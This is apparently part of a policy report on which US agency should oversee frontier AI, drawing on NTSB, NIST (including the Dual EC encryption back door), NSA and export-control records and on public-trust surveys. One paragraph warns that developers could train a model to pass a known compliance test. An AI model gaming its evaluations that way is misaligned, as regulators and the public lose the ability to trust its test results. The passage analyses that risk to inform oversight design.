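A dispute over Tesla's Cybercab, a taxi without a steering wheel or pedals, shows how much self-certification leaves to the company. On 3 September 2026 Tesla put a few Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas, after certifying that they met every applicable federal standard. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency wants to know how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards don't apply to such a car. Zoox, a rival, had instead requested and received an exemption. The technology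 writer Karl Bode reports that Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, took the audit as a sign that the agency was "super frustrated with Tesla".

The agency is also writing rules again. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles built only to drive themselves (Popa, 2026, *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*). A month later the administration was working on requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). NHTSA will have to write them with far fewer people, since its staff fell from 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026). By its latest report to Congress, the agency had finished only 38 of the 57 rules required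 by three transportation laws since 2012.

The Chrysler case may be an obstacle again, because courts have taken it to mean that a compliance test must give identical results whenever testers repeat it exactly. Mashaw and Harfst describe NHTSA's worry that a company could easily program a car to pass a fixed test, so the result would show little about how the car drives anywhere else. Similarly, AI developers could train a model to pass a known test. Congress could avoid the problem by stating in any AI testing law that officials may vary their tests and keep some of them secret.

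### The board that can only recommend

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents and many serious road, rail, marine and pipeline accidents. It began in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation. Congress made it fully independent in 1975 because lawmakers thought it couldn't properly criticize other agencies while it belonged to one. The board can demand evidence, publish the probable cause of an accident and recommend changes, but it can't write rules, order recalls or fine anyone.

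The board has to persuade people, so its reputation matters even more than a regulator's. By its own count, recipients have adopted more than 80% of its roughly 15,000 recommendations. That is a remarkable record for a body that can't compel anyone, but the figure makes it look somewhat better than it is, because the board decides what counts as adoption and counts a new checklist the same as a new braking system.

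The figure also doesn't show long delays. In 1970 the board started recommending technology that automatically stops trains before they collide. Congress required it in 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people, and railroads finished installing it in 2020. In 1988 the board called for fire detection in the kind of cargo hold that later burned on the ValuJet flight. The FAA decided the benefits didn't justify the cost, and changed its mind only after the 1996 crash.

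Companies can ignore the board's recommendations, as Tesla did. In 2017, after a fatal crash involving Autopilot, the board asked six carmakers to limit such systems to the roads they were designed for and to monitor drivers' attention better. Five replied, but in February 2020 the board's chairman complained that Tesla had not responded in 881 days. Tesla couldn't ignore NHTSA's 2023 recall, which dealt with much the same weakness.

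An AI incident investigator could hope for a similar adoption rate, but an average means less in an industry with a handful of frontier developers, because a single refusal would leave a large share of the risk in place. The Transportation Secretary must answer the board's recommendations within 90 days, and Congress could require AI developers to answer an investigator publicly by a similar deadline. Congress would also need a regulator that could act on advice a developer rejected.

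The case for independence is better for an accident investigator like the NTSB than for regulators in general. The NTSB approves no products, so it has no earlier decision to defend, unlike the FDA office that approved Vioxx. That is a good reason to keep an AI investigator out of the agency that clears models for release. But this separation wouldn't protect the investigator from the White House. President Trump removed the NTSB's vice chair in May 2025.

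The National Transportation Safety Board often depends on manufacturers' engineers to interpret the evidence. It lets them help establish the facts but excludes them when it decides on the cause. It can also expel a company that breaks the rules, as it did in 2018 when it removed Tesla from an investigation for releasing information early. An AI investigator would need developers' help at least as much, because outsiders can't easily reconstruct what a model did.

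If senators revive the AI Safety Board bill, they should require developers to keep logs of what their models do, as detailed as those from aircraft flight recorders, so that the evidence still exists when investigators ask for it.

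## What the records of NIST, the NSA and the export control bureau show

NIST usually has even less power than the NTSB, which can demand evidence. In a press release, NIST (2014) called itself a "non-regulatory agency" whose work helps American industry compete. Companies provide much of what NIST knows about their products, and they can refuse to do so.

The NSA and Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports of sensitive technology, have more power than NIST. Each also has to serve conflicting aims.

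### Why companies cooperate with NIST

Companies cooperate with NIST because its tests can help them and it can't punish them. Developers of face recognition software, for example, send their algorithms to NIST, which runs them on its own collection of photographs and publishes the results under each developer's name. In 2019, NIST reported that many of the 189 algorithms it had tested wrongly matched Asian and Black faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. Developers kept submitting algorithms, since a high ranking helps them sell to governments. But Amazon, whose software some police had used, didn't take part, and NIST had no power to require it to.

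Congress has given NIST stronger powers in one field without turning it into a regulator. A 2002 law lets NIST subpoena evidence when it investigates building collapses, but bars anyone from using its reports in a lawsuit for damages. NIST investigated the World Trade Center collapse under this law and recommended changes to building codes, which other bodies could adopt or ignore.

A strong technical reputation once protected NIST's predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, from its own department. In the early 1950s the bureau found that a battery additive called AD-X2 did nothing useful. The maker complained, and in 1953 Commerce Secretary Sinclair Weeks forced out the bureau's director, Allen Astin, saying that the bureau had ignored the verdict of the marketplace. Scientists protested, many of the staff threatened to resign, and Weeks gave Astin his job back. The attempt to remove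 Astin came close to capture in the strict sense, since a company's complaint prompted it, and it failed because an outside audience cared about the bureau's honesty. But the case is more than 70 years old, and far less money was at stake than with a frontier model.

Nobody has tested how enforcement duties would affect companies' cooperation with NIST. A developer that volunteers an embarrassing result today can expect help understanding it. If NIST could also fine the developer or block its model, the developer's lawyers would probably want to approve every file before NIST saw it. Companies that fear the FDA still give it plenty of data, but only because they can't sell a drug otherwise. A weak enforcement power might therefore be the worst arrangement for NIST, because it would make companies cautious without making them hand over their records.

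### How a suspected back door entered a NIST standard

NIST's worst loss of trust came from working with the NSA on encryption. Encryption depends on random numbers, which software usually generates by using an algorithm to stretch an unpredictable seed into a long series that looks random. Anyone who can predict the series can work out the secret keys and read the messages.

In *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, Kelsey (2015), a NIST cryptographer who helped write the standard, describes what went wrong. NIST and the NSA worked on two sets of standards for random number generators, one for a banking standards group, starting in 1998, and one for NIST itself. The same people wrote both. The NSA supplied two of the four algorithms in NIST's version, including Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC).

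Dual EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying such a point by a number is easy, but working out the number from the result is extremely hard. At each step the generator takes a secret number r, releases most of the digits of r × Q as its random output, and uses r × P to produce its next secret. An outsider who sees the output can't find r, and so can't predict later output.

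But the person who chose the points may have picked a number d, set P = d × Q, and kept d. Because d × (r × Q) equals r × P, that person could multiply the output by d to get the generator's next secret and predict every later number. The generator holds back 16 bits of each output, but a computer can quickly try all 65,536 possibilities.

The points can be chosen in a way that proves nobody has such a key. According to Kelsey, the standard describes how, but nobody seems to have used the method. Reviewers noticed the possible back door and a slight bias in the numbers while the standard was still a draft, but the drafters didn't properly fix either. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* uses patent filings to show that both the NSA and Certicom, an encryption company, knew about the back door by 2005.

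NIST published the standard in June 2006. A month later, Certicom's patent application became public, with examples of how to exploit Dual EC. In 2007, two Microsoft researchers described the back door at a cryptography conference, but NIST still kept the algorithm on its approved list.

Companies had little technical reason to use the generator. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen point out in *Dual EC* that it was much slower than the alternatives and its numbers were less random. But the security company RSA made it the default in a popular toolkit, and Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that called for making it the default. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

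In September 2013, newspapers reported on documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked. The documents described a secret program to weaken encryption, partly by influencing public standards. NIST reopened its standards for comment and "strongly" advised against using Dual EC, according to Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door* (2013).

Strong circumstantial evidence suggests that the NSA has the master key, though nobody outside the agency has proved it. The danger also extended beyond American spying. In December 2015 Juniper Networks announced that somebody had tampered with its firewall software. Researchers found that the intruders had replaced Q with a point of their own, which could have let them read customers' encrypted traffic.

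### What NIST changed after the scandal

NIST asked its main advisory committee, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, for an outside review, and the committee recruited seven experts, including the cryptographer Ron Rivest and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf. The committee's report, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), urged NIST to hire more cryptographers, involve outsiders more, and hold open competitions for new algorithms where it could. It said NIST could still take the NSA's advice but had to be able to "reject it when warranted". The committee also told NIST's leaders to review the requirement to work with the NSA and ask for changes where that requirement hindered NIST's work.

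Kelsey attributes the failure partly to NIST's reliance on the NSA for expertise in elliptic curves, which NIST lacked. The drafting group was also small and played down outside criticism, one member championed Dual EC, and the group wanted products that already used the algorithm to meet the standard. NIST's records were so poor that its staff later struggled to reconstruct what had happened. Kelsey's explanation involves neither bribery nor pressure from industry. An AI office could easily defer to developers because they know more, just as NIST deferred to the NSA.

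NIST changed its procedures. It promised to name NSA coauthors as authors, after listing some of them only in the acknowledgments. It would consider algorithms from the NSA only after public analysis. NIST also planned to publish every comment on a draft, answer it in public, and keep its notes. Kelsey thought these changes were mostly "not enough" and put more hope in independent expertise and a different culture at NIST. He noted that the two agencies "have different missions", a difference that had apparently not guided their work before.

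The best evidence that NIST recovered is its work on post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. In 2016 it invited cryptographers everywhere to submit algorithms, then let anyone attack them. In 2022 two researchers broke one of the remaining candidates in about an hour on an ordinary computer, and NIST dropped it. NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, and companies around the world have adopted them. Outsiders had also spotted the flaw in Dual EC, but the people who wrote that standard were able to ignore them.

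The damage to the NSA's reputation lasted longer. When the agency proposed two new algorithms, Simon and Speck, to the International Organization for Standardization, experts from allies including Germany, Japan and Israel resisted. They feared that the NSA was promoting the algorithms because it could break them. Nobody had shown that it could, but the organization turned them down in 2018.

Senator Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act would bring the two agencies together again. NIST would house a risk board, and the NSA would test the models. If NIST published standards that relied on NSA tests it couldn't repeat or reject, NIST's reputation would again depend on the NSA's motives.

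### The NSA's two missions

The NSA's two missions, defending American systems and breaking into foreign ones, require the same rare skills, and the agency says it employs more mathematicians than any other organization in the country. It also has secure buildings, staff with clearances, and decades of experience finding weaknesses that others miss. It is therefore one of the few government agencies that could attack a frontier model as capably as a hostile state might. However, the Snowden leaks showed that it cannot always protect its secrets.

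The missions conflict when the agency finds a flaw in widely used software. It can tell the maker, which protects Americans, or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. Officials from several agencies weigh such cases in the government's Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The cybersecurity expert Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the process is biased toward secrecy.

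The NSA has kept some software flaws secret to exploit them and reported others to the software's maker. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years, until a group called the Shadow Brokers obtained the hacking tool it used. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, but that May criminals used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across Britain. In January 2020 the NSA reported another serious Windows flaw to Microsoft and publicly took credit for finding it.

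Outsiders often can't tell which mission the NSA is serving. In the 1970s it advised on the design of the Data Encryption Standard, and critics suspected it of planting a weakness. The NSA had favored a shorter key, which made the standard easier to break by trying every possible key. Its advice also strengthened the standard, but outsiders took about 15 years to establish this. Around 1990, academics discovered a new method of attack and found that the standard's designers had secretly protected against it.

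After Snowden's disclosures, a review group that President Obama had appointed recommended moving the NSA's defensive side into a separate agency. Obama did not follow the recommendation. In 2016 the NSA instead merged its offensive and defensive directorates, and in 2019 it created a new directorate for cybersecurity, still under the NSA's director.

The disclosures affected the NSA's audiences differently. Technology companies encrypted much more of their traffic, partly to keep the agency out. Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015, and the same year the EU's highest court struck down a data-sharing agreement with the United States, partly because of American surveillance. But presidents and military commanders kept relying on the agency, and its core powers survived. Reputation theory predicts this, because the audiences that mattered most to the NSA judged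 it by its results, while the others judged its honesty.

An AI testing team at the NSA would face the same conflict as the rest of the agency. If the team found a way around the safeguards of a model that foreign officials used, it could report the flaw to the developer or exploit it. Developers would know this when they handed over their model weights.

### Licensing exports at the Department of Commerce

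BIS has to balance trade and security in almost every decision. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires it to restrict exports that would significantly strengthen foreign militaries, but only after fully considering the effect on the American economy. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy also review license applications and can appeal the decisions.

BIS looks lenient judging by its approval figures. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2022 that the bureau had approved 94% of applications to export technology to China in 2020, and that less than half a percent of US exports to China had needed a license. Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS approved licenses worth $61 billion for suppliers of Huawei and $42 billion for suppliers of the chipmaker SMIC, according to documents that a House committee released. Both Chinese companies were on the US government's trade blacklist.

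These figures are weaker evidence than critics of BIS suggest. Companies rarely apply for a license they expect BIS to refuse, just as drug companies abandon drugs they expect the FDA to reject. The 94% also leaves out applications that BIS returned without a decision, and many licenses came with conditions. Judging whether the bureau approved too much would require knowing where the goods went and how buyers used them.

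Audits suggest that BIS often didn't know whether its controls worked. In 2006 the GAO found that the bureau had not systematically evaluated whether they protected national security or the economy, and that it mainly measured how fast it processed applications. In December 2024 Democratic staff on a Senate investigations subcommittee criticized BIS for relying heavily on chip companies to police themselves. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, reported in 2025 that BIS had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia, although smugglers were moving AI chips through the region. BIS can be tough when it has a strong case. In 2023 it fined the disk drive maker Seagate $300 million for selling to Huawei.

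The disputes over AI chips suggest that the president, not the export control bureau, decides the hardest cases. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China its H20 chip, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. In July, days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump, the government said it would grant the licenses. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from sales of such chips to China. Critics pointed out that the 2018 law forbids charging a fee for a license application.

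That December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200, with 25% of the revenue going to the government. In January 2026 BIS changed its rules to match, so that it would consider licenses for such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. In November 2025 it had also suspended a rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies for a year as part of a trade truce with China.

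A serious argument for selling the chips is that Chinese developers who depend on American hardware have less reason to help China build its own. But officials mainly cited trade talks and market share to explain the H20 decision, and didn't point to any new finding about the chip's military uses. The decision partly fits the strict definition of capture because Nvidia lobbied hard, but the company targeted the president, who overrode the bureau. A separate AI office in Commerce would be just as vulnerable to this. The department's export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 show that it can act forcefully when the White House wants it to, but they are little evidence of what it would do otherwise.

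### The encryption warnings of December 2026

The Department of Commerce has historically been the agency guarding against the spread of American encryption technology, according to the Reuters report in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). When AI companies privately told the government in 2026 that their models had found weaknesses in encryption already in use, the NSA took the lead. Nobody would describe the danger, so the public had to decide whom to believe about it.

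| Agency | What it told the public | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| NSA, 2 December | Owners of national security systems should speed up the move to post-quantum encryption, but there is no "immediate and widespread threat" | Which algorithms are weaker than people thought |
| NIST, 3 December | It remains confident in its post-quantum standards, and organizations should adopt them faster | Any assessment of the secret discoveries |
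| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), 3 December | The discovery is new and valid, and there is no immediate threat | Who made it and which algorithms it affects |

The NSA published its reassurance on its website, in a joint statement with the White House cyber office and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. Engineers took the warning seriously but didn't rely on the official wording alone. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) compared the new advice with the NSA's earlier recommendations and concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, a widely used family of algorithms, were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. The NSA still recommended the post-quantum standards, which he took as a sign that they were sound.

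Even people who distrust the NSA had reason to follow its advice. The agency was telling the owners of America's most secret systems to make the same change, and it was unlikely to sabotage those. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, also backed the faster transition. Following the advice didn't require much trust anyway. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) notes that new purchases for national security systems already had to use post-quantum algorithms from 1 January. The claim that there was no immediate threat required more trust, because outsiders couldn't check it.

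The NSA's advice may also not suit everyone. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin explains in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the agency has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more, while most people don't care who reads their shopping history then. He recalls that the NSA urged people to switch to elliptic curves in 2005, and in 2015 told those who hadn't switched not to spend much on it.

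NIST sets the civilian standards, so it would seem the natural agency to turn this into advice for hospitals, banks and shops. Its short statement said that it had assessed the results Anthropic reported, that its post-quantum standards were secure, and that it would reconsider how long older encryption would remain adequate (NIST, 2026). Soghoian thinks the assessment covered only a separate, published set of results. He complains that NIST said very little, while the NSA, which many cryptographers regard as a malicious actor, became the most useful source of technical information. NIST had repaired its reputation after Dual EC by working in the open, but that approach helps little when the evidence is secret.

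Britain's confirmation was a weaker second opinion than it first appeared. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the NCSC learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. Its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, vouched for the discovery but said questions about who made it and why the details were secret were "for NSA".

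The NSA has meanwhile gained considerable control over the research. Reuters reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI work on breaking encryption at the agency's request. The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for such work and give it a first look at important findings, though Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The companies complied without any public order, which shows how much authority the agency's expertise gives it. A first look would serve its spying mission as well as its defensive one, because it could exploit a weakness before anyone else knew to fix it. There is no public evidence that it has done so with these discoveries.

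Anthropic's published results, from the same week, caused much less confusion. They sounded alarming because they concerned the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards, but outside cryptographers could read the work and soon reported that it didn't threaten any encryption in use. The secret discoveries are evidently more serious, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. Still, it seems sensible for the government to do as Soghoian proposes and brief independent cryptographers, let them talk, and have NIST speak for it instead of the NSA. An AI agency with classified test results could likewise show them to outside experts who were free to say publicly whether they agreed with its conclusion, even if they couldn't say why.

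## What surveys and experiments show about public trust in agencies

Most people can't judge an agency by checking its warnings against its earlier advice, as cryptographers could with the NSA. Many know almost nothing about the regulators that oversee their food, cars and medicine. Surveys can measure whether people trust those agencies anyway, and experiments can test what would change their minds.

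### Measuring a reputation

For *Measuring bureaucratic reputation* (2019), Danbee Lee and Gregg Van Ryzin wrote 30 statements about public agencies, revised them with the help of 20 academics, and tested them on about 300 Americans. The statements covered the four dimensions of reputation as well as general impressions, but people's answers didn't separate into those categories. People who thought an agency was competent usually also thought it was honest and fair, so Lee and Van Ryzin combined the answers into a single score. People who gave an agency a high score were more willing to give it autonomy, money and power. That fits Carpenter's theory, though some people may rate an agency highly because they already want it to be powerful. *The bureaucratic reputation scale* (Andreeva and Willems, 2025) found that the scale worked the same way when people in four other countries used it to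 rate their national banks.

People who deal with an agency may see it in more detail. In *A Multidimensional Reputation Barometer for Public Agencies*, Overman, Busuioc and Wood (2020) wrote 41 statements about the European Chemicals Agency, which regulates chemicals in the EU. They sent surveys to about 2,100 people the agency had identified as stakeholders and received 361 and 347 completed surveys in two rounds, about a third of those sent. They then used factor analysis to find groups of statements that people tended to answer alike.

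Research on a chemicals regulator found three dimensions of reputation instead of four: performative, moral and procedural. Technical reputation largely merged with performative reputation, probably because a chemicals regulator can't do its job well without expertise. An AI testing office would also need expertise to do its job well.

Even these three dimensions were hard to tell apart in the second round, when the correlations between them ranged from 0.92 to 0.96 (1 would make them identical). When Overman and colleagues cut the survey to seven statements and looked only at the 203 people who had contact with the agency at least once a year, the highest correlation fell to 0.83, which is still high. Everyone else seemed to have one overall impression of the agency. But people may not always need contact with an agency to distinguish the dimensions. Son (2025), in *Measuring the multidimensional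 reputation of a medicines regulatory agency*, surveyed 1,000 members of the public in South Korea and also found three dimensions.

The seven statements in the European survey cover the quality of the agency's work, its effectiveness and competence, its mission, its influence on society, and whether it follows due process and correct procedures. None mentions industry. The researchers tested the statement that the agency "is independent from industry", but the answers didn't fit clearly into any dimension. An agency could therefore score well even if many people suspected that industry had captured it. More than half of the people in the first round worked in manufacturing, so the scores reflect companies' views of the agency more than the public's.

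### How much Americans trust the FDA

Feldman, Rand and colleagues, including Carpenter, asked 2,021 Americans in October 2022 how confident they were in the FDA on each of the four dimensions (*Trust in the Food and Drug Administration*, 2024). Confidence averaged 2.87 on a scale from 1 to 4. The FDA scored 3.06 for expertise but only about 2.8 for competence, acting in the public's interest, and following the rules. This gap is compatible with the finding that technical reputation is hard to separate from the rest, because people can rate an agency's expertise above its honesty and still raise or lower both ratings together.

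Doctors scored 3.09, drug companies 2.57 and Congress 2.10. People who trusted drug companies more tended to trust the FDA more, while trust in Congress or the president had no clear relationship with trust in the FDA. If most people saw the FDA as the industry's opponent, one would expect those who trusted drug companies more to trust the FDA less.

Politics and personal experience both predicted trust in the FDA. Each step toward the conservative end of a seven-point ideology scale lowered the odds of a higher trust score by 23%. Each step down in respondents' satisfaction with their own health care lowered the odds by 37%, even though the FDA doesn't provide that care. Women, people in rural areas, and people who paid less attention to health news also trusted the agency less.

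The respondents belonged to an online panel that anyone could join, and more than half had a university degree. The survey is therefore better evidence of differences between groups than of how much the whole country trusted the FDA.

### Trust follows party

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania regularly asks Americans how confident they are that health agencies are "providing the public with trustworthy information about matters concerning public health". In 2024, between 74% and 76% were confident in the FDA, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health. Confidence fell to 67% in 2025 and to between 60% and 62% in February 2026, according to the Partnership to End Addiction. Medical Economics (2026) reports that by August it was between 59% and 61%, while 87% were confident in their own doctor or nurse.

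In the 2022 FDA survey, when Joe Biden was president, liberals trusted the agency most. After Donald Trump returned to office, Democrats accounted for much of the fall in confidence, according to The Washington Times (2025). Party loyalty probably explains part of this, but the agencies had also changed. The FDA had lost thousands of staff and several leaders, which gave people reason to reconsider their trust. KFF's *The Sad State of Trust in the CDC and FDA* reports that even in the president's own party, only 50% had at least some confidence that the agencies would ensure the safety and effectiveness of prescription drugs.

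People also distinguish an agency's staff from its leaders. In February 2026, about two-thirds of Americans were confident in the health agencies' career scientists, but only about four in ten in Health Secretary Kennedy. An AI office might therefore keep more trust if its scientists announced test results under their own names, although a Commerce Secretary who wanted to control the message could stop them.

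Security agencies appear in fewer of these surveys. Lee and Van Ryzin, in *Bureaucratic reputation in the eyes of citizens*, analyzed a 2013 Pew Research Center poll in which 1,500 Americans rated 12 federal agencies. The CDC and NASA were rated higher than the IRS and the Department of Education, and people's ideology and general trust in government affected their ratings. The poll took place a few months after the Snowden leaks began, yet 54% of Americans viewed the NSA favorably. That result is old, and liking an agency that spies on foreign enemies is different from wanting it to decide which AI models Americans may use.

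### What changes people's minds

*Citizens' perceptions of the legitimacy of independent agencies* (Rimkutė and Mazepus, 2025) tested whether an agency's expertise causes people to trust it, using an experiment on 1,476 Dutch citizens. A survey can't show this, since people who trust an agency may assume that it has experts. Everyone in the experiment read about the European Food Safety Authority's advice on the weedkiller glyphosate. Some also read about the experts, data and methods behind the advice, and some read that the agency had a good or bad record on performance, procedure and ethics. All participants then said whether they accepted the advice, thought the agency had reached it reasonably, and trusted the agency. The table shows their average answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

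| What people read about the agency's record | No details about its science | Details about its science |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.03 | 4.74 |
| Good record | 4.28 | 4.74 |
| Bad record | 2.74 | 3.72 |

Researchers often express such effects as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by how much individual answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Details about the science raised acceptance by 0.47, and a bad record lowered it by 0.80. A good record raised it by only 0.09, which could easily be due to chance.

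However, the descriptions of the agency's record weren't equally persuasive. The bad record lowered people's opinion of the agency's reputation by about 2 points, while the good one raised it by only 0.6. That explains some of the difference between their effects on acceptance, but probably not all of it, because the bad record lowered acceptance about nine times as much as the good one raised it.

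This suggests that when governments choose an agency to oversee AI, avoiding one with a bad reputation matters more than finding one with a good reputation. A new regulator with no reputation might start with about as much public acceptance as a respected agency if it explained its methods. But 67% of the participants disagreed that they were very familiar with the food authority, so a few sentences could easily shape their opinion of it. It may be harder to change the minds of people who already have strong feelings about the NSA.

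### Independence and outside support

The same researchers then tested whether people care if an agency resists political pressure, in *Bureaucratic Responsiveness and Legitimacy* (Mazepus and Rimkutė, 2026). The 1,519 participants, from Slovakia and Finland, read that the food authority had given scientific advice on storing aged meat and that their national parliament wanted the advice changed. In some versions the agency refused, and in others it changed the advice to suit the parliament.

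Whether the agency resisted politicians or gave in to them made no significant difference to how legitimate people thought it was. Mazepus and Rimkutė suggest that some people admire an agency that stands up to politicians, while others think it should listen to elected representatives. Some people may also not have noticed whether the agency resisted, since those who read that it had refused rated it only 0.65 points more independent, on a scale from 1 to 7, than those who read that it had given in.

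The dispute itself seemed to lower the agency's ratings. People who read about the advice but not the political pressure rated the agency 4.64 on average, compared with 4.20 among those who read that it had resisted the pressure. If that holds for AI, a regulator may lose some public support whenever a president attacks one of its decisions, even if the decision is right. Legal independence could still protect the decision, but the public may not give the agency credit for resisting.

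Endorsements from other bodies, including the World Health Organization and food regulators in Japan, New Zealand and Canada, raised the agency's legitimacy slightly (*d* = 0.16). The effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for differences between the two countries. This is weak support for having foreign AI institutes confirm an American agency's results, though such checks can be worthwhile for other reasons.

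A statement that the agency cared about consumers and their families also raised the agency's ratings a little. Every participant rated the agency before and after reading the statement, so some of the improvement may have come from answering the same questions twice.

These experiments didn't vary secrecy or financial ties to industry, which would matter a lot for AI. Research on public consultation comes somewhat closer to addressing these issues. Consultation doesn't directly make people accept a regulator's decision, but they are more willing to accept its procedure if it hears from both companies and consumers. An AI agency that met mostly with developers would miss this benefit.

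People who work with regulators may react differently from the public. *What drives trust in regulatory agencies?* reports an experiment with 752 politicians, officials, interest groups and regulated organizations in six countries. Their trust in an agency didn't depend on whether it was national or European. This is one of the closest tests of whether an agency's place in government affects trust, but a national food agency and a European one differ much less than NIST and the NSA do.

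Public trust in an agency also doesn't guarantee that professionals will defer to it. Some hospitals declined to give Aduhelm even though the FDA had approved it. Similarly, an AI agency could be popular with voters while engineers at AI developers regarded its tests as useless.

### Who should oversee AI?

Pollsters studying AI usually ask about "the government" as a whole, and the results depend on whether they ask what it should do or how well it would do it. In a Pew survey published in April 2025, 62% of Americans had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use it responsibly. Yet 58% were more worried that the government wouldn't go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far, so many people apparently want the government to regulate AI even though they expect it to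 do so badly.

Trust in AI regulation also differs by party. In another Pew survey, published that October, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats.

When Gallup asked in 2025 who should test AI systems for safety, 72% of Americans chose independent experts. This result seems to support the independent verification organizations in some of the AI bills, but respondents may have been imagining university scientists and might feel differently about a private firm hired by the developer.

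A 2018 survey compared different parts of government, but it asked Americans whom they trusted to develop AI, not to oversee it. About half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers and the military. Intelligence agencies did somewhat worse than the military but better than the federal government in general. Few people at the time had used a chatbot like today's, so the survey is mainly of historical interest.

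No published experiment appears to have compared how people respond to different kinds of agency overseeing AI. A useful experiment would show people a news story in which an agency tests a new model and either approves or blocks it. The researchers would randomly vary whether the agency was the Department of Commerce, NIST, the NSA, the Department of Energy or a new regulator, and whether it published the results. They would ask participants beforehand whether they wanted AI development to speed up or slow down. The best test of legitimacy would be how people responded to decisions that went against their preference.

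The experiment would need a little over 600 people for each agency, or about 3,100 for all five, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as that of the foreign endorsements. Detecting a difference of the same size between Democrats' and Republicans' reactions would take about four times as many people. Researchers should also run a version in which the agency has recently missed a dangerous flaw, because a bad record had by far the largest effect in the Dutch experiment. They could then repeat the study after a change of president and with AI engineers, company lawyers and foreign regulators.

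## What has happened to AI oversight bodies in each kind of home since 2023

Since 2023, the United States has given parts of AI oversight to a standards institute, an intelligence agency, a trade department and the White House. Britain chose its science ministry, and the European Union chose its executive, the European Commission. These records are short and the bodies are still changing, but they are the only direct evidence about frontier AI oversight.

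### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The institute had no power to compel companies, so it tested models they agreed to share. OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to sign agreements, in August 2024.

Some of the AI Safety Institute's first critics worked at NIST. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that NIST employees were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe. They feared that his ties to effective altruism, a movement in which that worry is common, would compromise NIST's objectivity. The report relied on anonymous sources, so it is unclear how many people objected. The Commerce Secretary appointed Christiano a month later. Wilson's work on agency culture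 would predict this kind of conflict, because NIST's scientists specialize in measurement and the catastrophe Christiano worries about hasn't happened, so they can't measure it.

In November 2024 the institute began chairing a task force on testing AI for dangers to national security. Its members included the NSA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. This let a small office draw on weapons scientists and codebreakers it could not have hired. The task force continued after the change of president, and by May 2026 it had members from more than ten agencies.

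President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office but kept the institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It went on testing models, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) notes, though many people had expected it to turn from safety to speeding AI up. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order of 29 September 2026 that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". After that order, the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

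The center's duties changed more than its work did. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as industry's main contact in the government. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", such as help with hacking or biological weapons. It also represents the United States abroad, where it is supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

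CAISI's job of testing American models can conflict with its duty to oppose foreign restrictions on them. If it found a serious flaw in an American model, European officials could cite the finding to justify a restriction. There is no evidence that this conflict has changed a test result, but it gives foreign regulators a reason to doubt CAISI's clean results, much as they came to doubt the FAA's approval of Boeing's aircraft.

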